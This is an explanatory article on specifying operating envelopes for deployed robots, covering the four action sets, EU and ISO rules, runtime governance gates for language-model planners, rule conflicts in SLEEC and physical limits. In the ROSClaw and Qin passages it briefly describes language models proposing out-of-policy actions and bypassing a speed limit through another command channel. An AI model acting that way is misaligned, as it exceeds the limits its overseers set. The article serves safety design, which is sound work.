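# Robot operating envelopes: how to specify which actions are permitted, conditional, approval-required and prohibited

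## What a robot operating envelope is

A robot operating envelope is a written specification of what one deployed robot may do, within which limits, under which conditions and with whose approval. It also states when the robot must stop or call for help, and how to check whether an action worked. Manufacturers have long supplied industrial robots with limits on reach, speed and load. An envelope adds limits on the actions themselves, which matter most for robots that receive instructions in ordinary language and choose their own steps to carry them out.

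One line from the envelope of a hospital delivery robot could look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Open the door of the ward 4 supply room with the arm |
| Limits | Base speed up to 0.3 m/s; force on the handle up to 30 N |
| Conditions | The robot holds a current delivery order for that room; nobody stands within the swing of the door |
| Approver | None from 07:00 to 19:00; the nurse in charge at other hours |
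| Stop triggers | A person enters the swing of the door; the force reaches its limit; the robot loses track of its position |
| Result check | After the robot has passed through, the door sensor reads "closed and latched" |

Deleting a field shows why the line needs all six. Without the result check, the robot could comply with every other entry and still leave the medicine room open. Without the approver, anyone able to place an order at three in the morning could have the room opened.

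An envelope consists of all such lines for one deployment, sorted into four action sets: permitted, conditional, approval-required and prohibited. The door line is conditional by day and approval-required by night. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ties every claim about a robot's trustworthiness to a particular system configuration, set of tasks, body, environment and authority structure, and an envelope is specific to the same things. Two hospitals that buy the same robot need two envelopes, because their doors, staff and rules differ.

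Two imagined robots serve as running examples. The hospital robot has a wheeled base and one arm. It delivers supplies, opens doors and uses lifts, and nurses give it errands in plain words. The loading arm is a fixed factory arm that takes metal blanks from a tray, places them in a machine tool and removes the finished parts, while a worker beside it refills the tray. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) technical manual, describes machine-tool loading as an established use of robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of the international standard ISO 10218, covers workplaces that exclude the public and where the people present are working adults. The loading arm fits that description, but the hospital robot does not, because it meets patients, visitors and children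 who have not been trained to work near it.

### Neighbouring terms

Engineers already use several terms and documents that overlap with the operating envelope. The closest in name is the work envelope, the volume an arm can reach. The hardware determines this volume, so it stays the same whether the arm loads lathes or packs chocolates.

An operational design domain (ODD), a concept from automated driving, is the set of environmental and operating conditions that engineers designed an automated system to handle. For the hospital robot, it might include level floors, indoor lighting and corridors above a certain width. An ODD can supply some of the conditions in an operating envelope, but it does not specify which actions the robot may take under those conditions, such as opening a particular door in a suitable corridor.

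A task description specifies what someone wants done, for example "take these dressings to ward 4". One envelope governs thousands of such tasks, including many that nobody foresaw when writing it.

A risk assessment is the document most easily mistaken for an envelope, since it also deals with tasks, limits and protective measures. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires a manufacturer to determine the machine's limits, identify its hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and then eliminate or reduce them. OSHA describes a task-based method in which assessors rate each pairing of a task with a hazard by how severe an injury could be, how often a person is exposed and whether the person could get out of the way. They combine the ratings into a risk level, which determines how strong the protective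 measures have to be. The envelope states the 30 N limit on the door handle in a form that programmers and nurses can apply, and the assessment contains the reasons for that limit.

A risk assessment and an operating envelope also differ in scope. The Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury or damage to health. An assessment confined to that definition can leave out a robot opening the records room for a curious visitor, because nobody is injured, but an envelope should cover it.

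### From spaces to actions

In industrial robotics, "envelope" has traditionally meant a volume. OSHA's glossary treats "envelope" and "space" as interchangeable, and the chapter distinguishes four spaces around a robot.

The maximum space includes the furthest designed movements of every part of the robot, including its gripper and whatever the gripper holds. For the loading arm, this is very roughly a sphere, and part of it may lie beyond the fence, in the aisle. Limiting devices, such as a hard stop on a joint, reduce the maximum space to the restricted space, whose boundary includes the distance the arm needs to stop after a limiting device acts. The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the arm uses in its programmed motions, which here consists of the tray, the chuck of the machine tool and the paths between them. The safeguarded space appears in the chapter's drawing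 but has no glossary entry. In ordinary usage, it is the area that fences, light curtains or scanners protect, so that a person either cannot enter or stops the robot by entering.

The operating space lies within the restricted space, which lies within the maximum space. If *X*(*t*) is the set of points that the arm and its load occupy at time *t*, and *R* is the restricted space, the arm complies when *X*(*t*) ⊆ *R* at every *t*. This test is purely geometric, so the result does not depend on whether the arm picked up the right part, who ordered the movement or whether the part was firmly seated in the chuck.

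Industrial practice limits speed and force as well as position. OSHA lists safety functions for both, and gives 250 mm per second as the maximum speed while a worker teaches the robot its motions by hand. These limits on motion were nearly enough for a fixed program, because people had already made the other decisions. The programmer chose the part, the factory authorised the job by loading the program, and a fixture held each blank in the same place, so closing the gripper there reliably grasped a blank. According to the chapter, a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant.

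Accidents tend to happen when that assumption fails. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents occurred outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. In one of its examples, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker. A spatial limit on the arm would not have helped, because the path was the intended one. Even with a fixed program, the robot needed a condition of the kind an envelope contains, that it restart only when nobody is within reach.

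A robot that chooses its own actions needs a much more detailed operating envelope than one that doesn't. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to "clear the corridor outside ward 4". The robot has to decide what to move when the corridor contains an empty box, a resuscitation trolley and a wheelchair whose owner is in the bathroom. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls part of this problem the semantic-physical gap, meaning that abstract instructions leave out the geometry, dynamics and contact constraints needed to carry them out. The survey also describes an action-consequence gap, in which the same command has different physical consequences depending on the state of the world. For example, pushing a trolley aside is usually harmless, but it can make someone leaning on it fall. The wording of a command is therefore not enough to judge whether it is safe, so an envelope has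 to specify the conditions under which the robot may carry it out.

A well-built controller will move the trolley smoothly, within every speed and force limit, whether the request came from the nurse or from a visitor. According to the survey, dependable control cannot determine whether a high-level goal is appropriate or authorised. In an envelope, the conditions and the approver provide that information.

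Results need their own limits because finishing a task is weak evidence that the robot did it properly. The survey objects to task-completion rates because they mix safe successes with successes achieved through unsafe behaviour. A cleared corridor looks the same whether the robot moved the resuscitation trolley to its marked bay or into a locked cupboard. The survey bases its argument on how such systems are built, not on a count of hospital incidents, so it is better evidence that these limits are needed than of how often they would matter.

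Even a slow, weak robot needs limits based on what its actions mean in context. Low speed and force can prevent bruises and crushed fingers, but misplacing a resuscitation trolley or unlocking a medicine room takes hardly any force and can still lead to harm. OSHA similarly notes that factory robots with payloads as low as 3 kg look harmless but can still work in very dangerous applications.

### Who writes which part

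No single party knows enough to write the whole envelope. The manufacturer knows how quickly the arm can stop, but not which hospital ward it will work in. The integrator is the company that combines the robot with grippers, sensors and other equipment into a working application. The deploying organisation, such as a factory or hospital, knows its own staff and rooms.

| Party | Part of the envelope | Loading arm | Hospital robot |
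|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Physical limits and built-in safety functions | Rated load, stopping distance | Top speed, braking distance, maximum arm force |
| Integrator | Limits, stop triggers and result checks for the application | Restricted space, scanner zones, sensor for a seated part | Links to doors and lifts, stop zones around the base |
| Deploying organisation | Allowed tasks, site conditions, approvers | Approved part types, who may restart the cell | Rooms, hours, the nurse in charge |

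The first two rows follow a division that standards and law already make. ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the integrated application. ISO explains that the first part treats the robot as partly completed machinery, which the European Union defines as an assembly that cannot in itself perform a specific application. A robot arm alone has no application, so its manufacturer has no actions to list. ISO applies the same logic to work alongside people, where engineers can validate an application as collaborative but not a robot by itself.

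Legal titles do not always match these everyday roles. Under the Regulation, an integrator that builds a loading cell and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of that machinery, and a factory that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer. Both must carry out the risk assessment and draw up the technical documentation.

In the United States, OSHA expects the integrator to assess the risks of each application, ideally together with the employer and the workers. The employer verifies the result on site before the first start and keeps the application in that state afterwards. This includes checking stopping performance and comparing checksums, which are numbers computed from the stored safety settings, to detect any changes to those settings.

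The deploying organisation may fill in its own row but cannot freely change the others. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation, and this expressly includes the machine's learning phase. For example, a hospital can lower the robot's speed outside the children's ward, but it cannot switch off the scanner to catch up on late deliveries.

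A deployer that puts another company's AI model into a robot, or fine-tunes the existing one, may itself become a manufacturer if the change counts as a "substantial modification", according to Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Gets A Body*. The definition in the European Union's Regulation covers changes that the manufacturer did not foresee and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or strength. A new language model that misreads errands more often could make the robot worse at its job without meeting that second requirement.

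### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III comes close to requiring an operating envelope for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that is meant to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The same passage requires that people can correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for one year.

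This wording comes from the consolidated text of 29 May 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim was to handle AI in machinery mainly through machinery law, so that in principle a manufacturer needs no separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must now bring the relevant AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The January date appears to stand, since the research institute RISE still gives it in *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a notice for an autumn 2026 webinar.

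The rule leaves its main terms undefined. Neither the definitions in Article 3 nor those at the head of Annex III cover "self-evolving behaviour", and Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes the term as a regulatory grey area. It is therefore debatable whether the term covers the hospital robot, whose language model may have learned everything before delivery and not changed since.

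"Task and movement space" is ambiguous too. Roboticists use "task space" for the positions and orientations that a tool can take. If that is the meaning here, the phrase describes two volumes and adds little to the four spaces above. The phrase could also mean a task, in the sense of a job, and a space for movement. This second reading seems better, though it is an inference, because the rule restricts "actions", a word that a purely geometric limit would hardly need.

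The rule also doesn't specify who defines the task, or in how much detail. The manufacturer is the natural choice, since the European Union requires it to determine the machine's limits, including its intended use. But "delivers supplies within the hospital" and the line about the supply-room door both define a task. The first would arguably satisfy the wording of Annex III, but only the second is specific enough for a programmer to test a command against.

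## Sorting actions into permitted, conditional, approval-required and prohibited

For a programmer to test a command against an envelope, the envelope has to give an answer for every command the robot can issue. Mathematically, that makes it a function:

*E*(*a*, *s*, *c*) ∈ {permitted, conditional, approval-required, prohibited}

The first argument, *a*, is the action, which consists of a skill (a bounded unit of behaviour that the robot can call, such as "grasp" or "open door"), the object, the place and parameters such as speed or force. The state *s* is what the robot's records contain when the request arrives, including the time, the robot's position, the load in its gripper and the person who gave the order. The deployment context *c* covers what rarely changes, such as the building, the roles of the staff and whether the robot is in normal service or under maintenance.

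For the same action on the supply-room door, *E* returns "conditional" by day and "approval-required" by night because the state differs. A skill can't be classified by itself, since "open door" could fall into any of the four sets, depending on the door.

### The four sets

An action is permitted if the robot may start it at once, within the limits that apply to all its movements. It is conditional if the robot may start it only after confirming, with its own sensors or records, that every condition on a list is met. It is approval-required if the robot may start it only after a person in a named role has approved that particular request. It is prohibited if no check or person can allow it in the current state. It stays prohibited until the state changes or someone with authority over the envelope rewrites the rule.

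| Set | What releases the action | Hospital robot | Loading arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Nothing further | Drive to the charging dock | Open the empty gripper at the rest position |
| Conditional | Facts that the robot checks | Enter a lift, if the floor area is free | Place a blank in the chuck, if the spindle has stopped |
| Approval-required | The decision of a named person | Carry a controlled drug | Restart after a collision |
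| Prohibited | Nothing in the current state | Push an occupied bed | Hand a blank directly to the worker |

Whoever writes the envelope decides conditional actions in advance, because the same facts always lead to the same answer. When an action requires approval, a person decides at the time, and the robot reads a record of that decision, such as whether the nurse pressed "yes". The nurse in charge can refuse to open the supply room even when every listed fact is in order, perhaps because someone stole from it an hour ago. If she would say yes whenever the facts were right, her approval should be replaced with a condition. A person should judge any requirement that no sensor or record can settle, such as "the patient is calm enough".

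The boundary between permitted and conditional actions depends on what the robot's state contains. If its records were complete and always current, the robot could evaluate every condition as soon as a request arrived, and no action would need to be classed as conditional. But facts go out of date at different speeds. A delivery order remains valid for hours, while somebody can step into a door's path within a second, so the robot has to check the doorway again just before it moves.

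### A formal model of the decision

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software architecture that makes such decisions while a robot is working. An agent, such as a planner built on a language model, proposes an action. A "capability package" defines a skill the robot can execute. A separate governance layer then determines what may run now, given the active policies, the context and the latest observations.

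Each capability package has a record with eight fields. Qin and colleagues give a simplified example for grasping:

| Field | Content | Entry for grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifier of the skill | grasp_object |
| Interface | Inputs and outputs | Inputs: the object and the grasp pose |
| Preconditions | What must be true before the start | Object visible; arm ready |
| Postconditions | What must be true afterwards | Object secured |
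| Permissions | Authority needed to call the skill | Manipulation |
| Risk | Level of operational risk | Medium |
| Rollback | How to reverse or recover | Release and retract |
| Environment profile | Settings in which the skill may run | Simulation; real robot only with a guard |

The record describes grasping in general, so its entries are the same for a folded towel and a scalpel. "Release and retract" is a reasonable way to recover with the towel but could be dangerous with the scalpel. An envelope therefore also needs policies that refer to the object and the place.

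A request passes through an admission gate and then a policy guard. The admission gate checks that the skill exists and is registered for the current environment, and that the caller has the necessary permissions. It then accepts, rejects, defers (if the request may become valid later) or escalates the request. The policy guard evaluates the request with its actual parameters. Each of its rules specifies a condition on the request and its context, and whether to allow, modify, deny or escalate the request when that condition holds. For example, if people share the workspace, the guard may modify a grasp by lowering its force and speed.

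| Output of the policy guard | Nearest action set | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Permitted | Also the output for a conditional action whose checks have succeeded |
| Modify | None | The proposed version breaks a limit, but an altered version may run |
| Deny | Prohibited | Also the output for a conditional action with a condition that is false for the moment |
| Escalate | Approval-required | Also covers unexpected situations for which nobody planned an approval |

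These differences arise because each output applies to one request at one moment, while the sets are part of a standing specification. If a hospital robot receives "deny" at the supply room, the output doesn't specify whether the robot should wait for someone to leave the doorway or abandon the errand. The policy guard doesn't distinguish these cases, whereas the admission gate uses "defer" for the first and "reject" for the second.

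"Modify" has no equivalent among the four sets because an envelope sets speed and force limits in each line. When a request exceeds a line's speed limit, someone has to decide whether the software should correct the request or send it back. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has an output similar to "modify" called "restrict", such as reducing speed near a person. Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, chose to send requests back. Their software connects language models to robots that run ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. It either allows a command or blocks it and returns a reason, so that the model can plan again.

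Sending a request back to the planner is slow, because each language model call in their system took one to three seconds. Correcting the request is quicker, but the planner may then work from false assumptions about the action. Reducing speed usually only causes a delay, while reducing grip force can make the robot drop a full bottle. A sensible compromise would be to correct speeds automatically and send requests that need a change in force back to the planner.

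Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both gates, provided the architecture has no other channel to the motors. The proof does not establish whether the policies are right. In their simulated trials, about 4% of unauthorised requests still got through.

Some evidence also supports keeping the decision outside the language model. Cardenas and colleagues ran four language models with the same robot, instructions and limits, and found that the rate of proposed actions outside the policy differed between models by a factor of up to 4.8. If a hospital relied on the model's own judgement, a routine model update could therefore noticeably change how the robot behaves.

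### Actions that nobody listed

An envelope needs a default rule for actions it doesn't cover. The rule can either permit those actions (default-permit) or prohibit them (default-prohibit).

*ROSClaw* uses default-prohibit. The software regularly scans the robot for everything it can do and gives the list to the language model for information only. A separate list sets what the model may use. On Cardenas and colleagues' small wheeled robot, the model could send speed commands and navigation goals and read the sensors, but it could not change the robot's settings or call its other services. They restricted it this way because a model can easily bypass a speed limit on one command channel if it can send movements through another. With default-permit, whoever writes the specification would have to find every such channel, and missing one could defeat the limit.

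Default-permit is therefore only as good as its list of prohibitions, and probably no one can complete that list for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. The advantage of default-permit is that the robot remains useful in situations the author didn't foresee.

Default-prohibit has the opposite problem, because it blocks harmless actions that the envelope doesn't mention. If a nurse asks the hospital robot to pick up a clean glove from the floor and the envelope doesn't cover gloves, the robot refuses. After enough refusals, staff will ask for a broader entry, such as "pick up any small object", which also covers used needles. Broader entries like this can slowly turn a default-prohibit envelope into a default-permit one. The loading arm hardly has this problem, because it handles a few approved parts and is rarely needed for anything else.

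Treating unlisted actions as approval-required is a compromise, but it moves the work to the approver, so it is practical only if such requests are rare. For the hospital robot, it seems best to prohibit unlisted skills and require approval for listed skills applied to unlisted objects. The nurse can then approve the glove, but a newly installed skill for using a drill stays blocked until someone has assessed it.

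Whoever writes the envelope must also decide what happens if the software that applies it crashes. The design by Qin and colleagues halts all actions in that case, which they acknowledge may cause failures when time is critical. For example, a robot that halts halfway through a lift door can't do anything unauthorised, but it blocks the lift.

### When rules conflict

An action can match several rules that place it in different sets. The proofs by Qin and colleagues assume that policies don't contradict each other, so whoever writes the rules has to remove conflicts beforehand or adopt an order of precedence. A cautious order puts prohibition first, then approval, condition and permission. With the sets numbered from 0 for permitted to 3 for prohibited, *E* returns the highest number among the matching rules, and the default rule applies only if none match.

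Suppose a nurse asks the hospital robot to take a sealed box of morphine along the ward 4 corridor. Three rules match:

- The robot may carry sealed boxes (permitted).
- It may enter the ward 4 corridor if no bed is moving there (conditional).
- It may carry controlled drugs if the nurse in charge agrees (approval-required).

The strictest category that applies is approval-required, so the robot asks the nurse in charge for approval. Even if she agrees, the condition about beds still applies, so the robot checks the corridor before entering and waits if a bed is coming through.

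While the robot waits, the infection-control team marks the corridor as an isolation area. A fourth rule prohibits the robot from entering isolation areas, so the action is now prohibited and the nurse's approval no longer has any effect. A route through another corridor would be a different action, so the robot can propose it and receive a new classification.

The cautious order always gives an answer, regardless of the sequence in which people wrote the rules. Lawyers often let the more specific rule win instead, but that doesn't help here because neither "controlled drugs" nor "isolation areas" is a special case of the other. The cautious order also suits an envelope with several authors, because when a hospital adds a rule for an action that the manufacturer's rules already cover, the answer can become stricter but not more lenient.

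A prohibition overrides any permission, so any exception has to be part of the prohibition itself. If the envelope prohibits opening the records room, a later line permitting it during a fire has no effect. The prohibition has to read "do not open the records room unless the fire alarm is active".

### Obligations

The four sets cover actions a robot might start, so a robot that never starts anything never breaks a rule. Doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is holding something.

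If the air supply fails while the loading arm is holding a 12 kg steel blank above the tray in a compressed-air gripper, the grip slowly weakens. The envelope lets the arm move only if nobody is near the tray. If the worker is standing there, the arm complies with its envelope by staying still until the blank falls. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also notes that stopping can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something.

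Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, shows what is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, philosophers have compared these notions with necessity and possibility for many centuries. If O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, the other two notions follow from it:

- *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*.
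- *p* is prohibited if its opposite is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*.

An obligation to do something is a prohibition on not doing it. The four action sets contain no prohibitions on failing to act, so they contain no obligations. Defining permission as the absence of a prohibition corresponds to default-permit. Under default-prohibit, an action needs explicit permission, which philosophers call strong permission.

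For the loading arm, the missing obligation could be: "If the air pressure falls below 4 bar while the gripper holds a blank, lower the blank onto the nearest free support within three seconds." In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted (O*p* → P*p*). The envelope violates this principle because it also prohibits all movement while the worker is present. The author has to add an exception, such as allowing the arm to move slowly towards a support on the side away from the worker.

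The arm must also be physically able to comply. If the nearest support is five seconds away at some point on the arm's path, it cannot meet the obligation there, and the integrator has to add a support or change the path.

Obligations also need a place in the order of precedence, generally above conditions and approvals, because there is no time to find a supervisor when a blank is falling. It is harder to say in general whether an obligation should override a prohibition. The arm must not lower the blank onto the worker's hand, regardless of the air pressure. But a robot's obligation to call for help during a fire should override a prohibition.

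### SLEEC rules

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) is a robot rule language that can express obligations with deadlines. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules specify how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives. They could therefore supplement the four action sets but were not designed to replace them.

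A basic rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*", optionally with a further condition and a deadline. An "unless" clause adds an exception, which can require a different response. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the language to a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules, in plain words, are:

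- Smoke rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for 4 minutes.

These rules can conflict, even though each seems reasonable. Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule prohibits calls until minute 4. In general, if the ban lasts *b* minutes, the alarm sounds *t* minutes after the fall and the robot has *d* minutes to respond, the rules conflict when *t* + *d* ≤ *b*. With *b* = 4 and *d* = 2, they conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall.

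Software can find such conflicts. The method of Getir Yaman et al. translates each rule into a process, a formal description of the sequences of events and clock ticks that the rule allows. For each pair of rules, the tool compares the events and measurements they mention. Pairs with nothing in common need no further check. For the others, the tool keeps only the behaviour that both rules allow and searches it for a deadlock, a point from which nothing can happen next. In the example, the deadlock comes at minute 3, because the smoke rule does not let the clock advance without a call and the fall rule does not allow the call. The tool then outputs the sequence of events that led to the deadlock, so that people can see what went wrong.

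Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which works because *t* + 2 can never be 1 or less. But the shorter ban also applies when there is no fire, so when someone falls and refuses help, their refusal now binds the robot for one minute instead of four. An exception for smoke alarms would have resolved the conflict without this side effect. People still need to judge whether a repair is a good one, even after the software has shown that it is consistent.

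Checking rules in pairs misses some problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a second tool, which translates the whole set of rules into logic and also tests whether it blocks desirable behaviour. When applied to the home robot, the tool showed that the fall rule prevented the robot from calling for help if the person was unconscious and so could not assent. Calinescu and colleagues limited the exception to responsive people. The robot then needed a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person reacts.

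A robot can break its rules even when they are consistent. In another example from the same work, the designers let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A formal check of the design found a case where the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot missed the four-minute deadline.

In SLEEC, the last exception that applies decides what the robot does, whereas under the cautious order of precedence a prohibition outranks a permission. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Under the cautious order, separate rules for undress and distress would keep the curtains closed. SLEEC is more convenient for rules with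 many exceptions, but an added "unless" can make a rule more lenient, so every change needs a new review.

The published examples show that the tools can find real mistakes in small sets of rules, but not how well the method would work for a hospital with hundreds of rules from many departments. Conflicts between protecting people and respecting their wishes seem to be common, since *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) also describes one rule that blocks a caregiver notification that another requires.

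### The same knife in two places

When a cook asks the hospital robot for a knife, the robot may hand it over in the kitchen, handle first, if the recipient is on the kitchen staff. Carrying the same knife uncovered through the children's ward corridor should be prohibited. The skill and object are nearly the same in both cases, so an envelope that sorted actions only by skill or object would either prohibit the robot from helping the cook or allow it to carry an uncovered knife past children.

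Including the place and the state solves this problem but produces too many combinations to write a rule for each. A robot with 20 skills, 300 kinds of object and 60 places has 360,000 combinations, even before counting parameters and states. Rules therefore have to cover classes, such as "sharp objects" and "areas open to children", and the robot has to recognise that a letter opener, for example, is sharp. If it cannot classify an object, the safest choice is to apply the strictest rule that might fit.

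An action's category can also change while the robot is performing it. Suppose the robot is carrying an uncovered knife through a staff corridor, where this is allowed, and a child runs in. Carrying the knife is now prohibited, but the prohibition doesn't specify what the robot should do with the knife in its hand. Dropping it would end the prohibited action but make the situation worse. The envelope therefore also needs an obligation, for example to stop, keep hold of the knife and turn the blade away from the child.

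### Permitted steps with a prohibited result

Suppose one nurse asks the hospital robot to put a bottle of bleach in the ward's cleaning cupboard, and another later asks it to put an acidic descaler there. The envelope permits each delivery, but together they leave bleach and acid in the same cupboard, which the hospital prohibits because the two release chlorine gas if they mix.

This is the composition problem. The function *E* sorts one action at a time, but the harm depends on the combined result. Part of the solution is to prohibit results as well as actions. If *B* is the set of prohibited states, the robot should refuse any action *a* whose expected result, next(*s*, *a*), belongs to *B*. It would then refuse to put the descaler next to the bleach. For this to work, the state has to include the contents of the cupboard. The robot's delivery record isn't enough, because it won't include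 a bottle that a cleaner put there.

The robot should check its entire plan, including where the descaler will end up, before picking up the bottle. If it checks only one step ahead, it could collect the descaler, travel to the ward and only then discover that every cupboard it may use contains bleach. Each step would have been acceptable, but the robot would be holding a chemical it has nowhere to put.

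*LEGOS-SLEEC* presents a way to search for such problems in advance. It calls a set of rules "insufficient" if a robot can obey all of them and still do something undesirable. The person writing the rules describes an undesirable outcome, and the software searches for a sequence of events that leads to it without breaking a rule. The software can't discover dangers that nobody has described, so it could find the problem with the bleach and descaler only if somebody had listed "bleach and acid in one cupboard" as an outcome to avoid.

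Similarly, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that components that are reliable or verified individually can form an untrustworthy system if their assumptions don't match. For instance, a gripper that the manufacturer tested with dry parts may lose its hold on parts that the machine tool delivers covered in coolant. An accurate envelope for each component would not reveal this, so the integrator has to examine the assembled system.

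### Rules for skills and rules for motions

Rules can cover skills, such as "do not open the records room", or motions, such as "do not move the gripper faster than 0.25 m/s". Rules about skills can refer to purposes, objects and people, but they do not specify how the robot moves while it carries out the skill. Rules about motions apply whatever the robot is trying to do, but they cannot be used to distinguish the records room from a linen cupboard behind an identical door.

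In *ROSClaw*, the software blocks any speed command above 1.0 m/s that the language model sends directly. When the model sends a destination instead, the software checks only whether the model may use the navigation system, and leaves the speed to the robot's own controllers. If their limit is higher, the robot could exceed 1.0 m/s without breaking a rule at the upper level. An envelope should therefore apply its motion limits as close to the motors as possible, where every command has to pass. This is also better for fast reactions. For control loops that run in less than a millisecond, Qin and colleagues recommend handling safety in the controller or in hardware rather than in their governance layer.

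Some robots use learned policies that convert camera images directly into movements, without separate skills such as "grasp" or "open door" to which an author could attach rules. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their capability records may not work for such systems without changes to the architecture. Limits on speed and workspace still work, but they can't be used to require a nurse's approval before the robot transports morphine. A practical alternative is to have a planner choose among named skills and a learned policy carry out each one. The envelope can then govern the choice of skill, and motion limits can constrain the policy. The rules on skills still won't keep the robot out of the records room if the policy opens that door when told to open the linen cupboard.

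## Physical limits: space, speed, force and load

Motion limits are usually set well below what the robot can physically do. The loading arm's motors might be able to swing the gripper at 2 m/s, but the envelope allows only 0.25 m/s while a worker is teaching the arm its motions. If the control that enforces the lower speed fails, the arm can move at 2 m/s again.

An entry for a physical limit should therefore state a value, a unit, a tolerance, what enforces the limit and how reliably. Some illustrative entries for the two robots are:

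| Limit | Value and unit | Tolerance | What enforces it | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading arm: rotation of the base joint | 120° to either side | 2° while the stop absorbs the impact | Steel stop | Works without the control system |
| Loading arm: reach of the gripper over the tray | 400 mm | 30 mm of travel while stopping | Software limit on space | PL d |
| Loading arm: speed during teaching | 250 mm/s | 10 mm/s measuring error | Speed monitoring | PL d |
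| Loading arm: weight of a blank | 12 kg | 0.2 kg | List of approved parts | No rating |
| Hospital robot: base speed in corridors | 1 m/s | 0.05 m/s measuring error | Speed monitoring | PL d |

PL d is a reliability rating, explained below. The integrator has to allow for the tolerance when setting a limit. If the speed measurement can be 10 mm/s too low, a controller set to 250 mm/s would let the arm move at 260 mm/s, so the integrator has to set it to 240 mm/s. The last column shows which limits are weak. For example, only the list of approved parts stops a worker from putting a 15 kg blank on the tray, and several other limits are wrong if the blank is too heavy.

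### Limits on space and speed

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists four ways to limit a robot's motion: mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic. A mechanical limit is a block of steel that a joint cannot pass. It works even if the software has crashed, but moving it requires tools. An electro-mechanical limit is a switch that cuts the drive when a joint reaches a certain position, though the arm keeps moving while it brakes. With a software-based limit, the controller calculates the arm's position from joint sensors and stops the arm at a boundary. Dynamic limiting changes the boundary while the robot is working, for example by closing off the space above a tray whenever a worker is refilling it.

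Software limits can apply to joints or to space. A joint limit, such as "joint 2 stays between −30° and 90°", is simple to check, but a rectangular tray is hard to describe in joint angles. Limits on space are easier to match to a floor plan. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot* describes one way to apply them: the controller represents the tool and the elbow as spheres and keeps them inside or outside a set space. The elbow needs its own sphere because it can swing into the worker while the gripper stays above the tray. The manual also includes a limit on the tool's orientation, which the hospital robot could use to keep an open container upright.

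A speed limit must specify which point on the robot it applies to, usually the tool centre point at the working end of the tool, and what the speed is measured relative to. If the hospital robot drives at 0.3 m/s while its arm reaches forward at 0.25 m/s, the gripper approaches a stationary person at 0.55 m/s, even though the arm complies with its own limit. Factories have the same problem when an arm travels along a rail. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, notes that manufacturers must now explain how to apply the robot's speed limit when its base is moving. She chaired the working group that revised ISO 10218 and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots.

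### Performance levels

A performance level (PL) rates how unlikely a safety function is to fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. ISO 13849-1 defines the scale, which runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). A scanner that should stop the loading arm when the worker comes too close fails dangerously if the arm keeps moving. A fault that stops the arm for no reason delays work but doesn't count as dangerous.

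According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a robot's safety functions can reach PL d under the new edition with a simpler circuit than before if they have fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That limit is equivalent to about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. At that rate, a thousand robots running day and night could have nearly four such failures a year between them.

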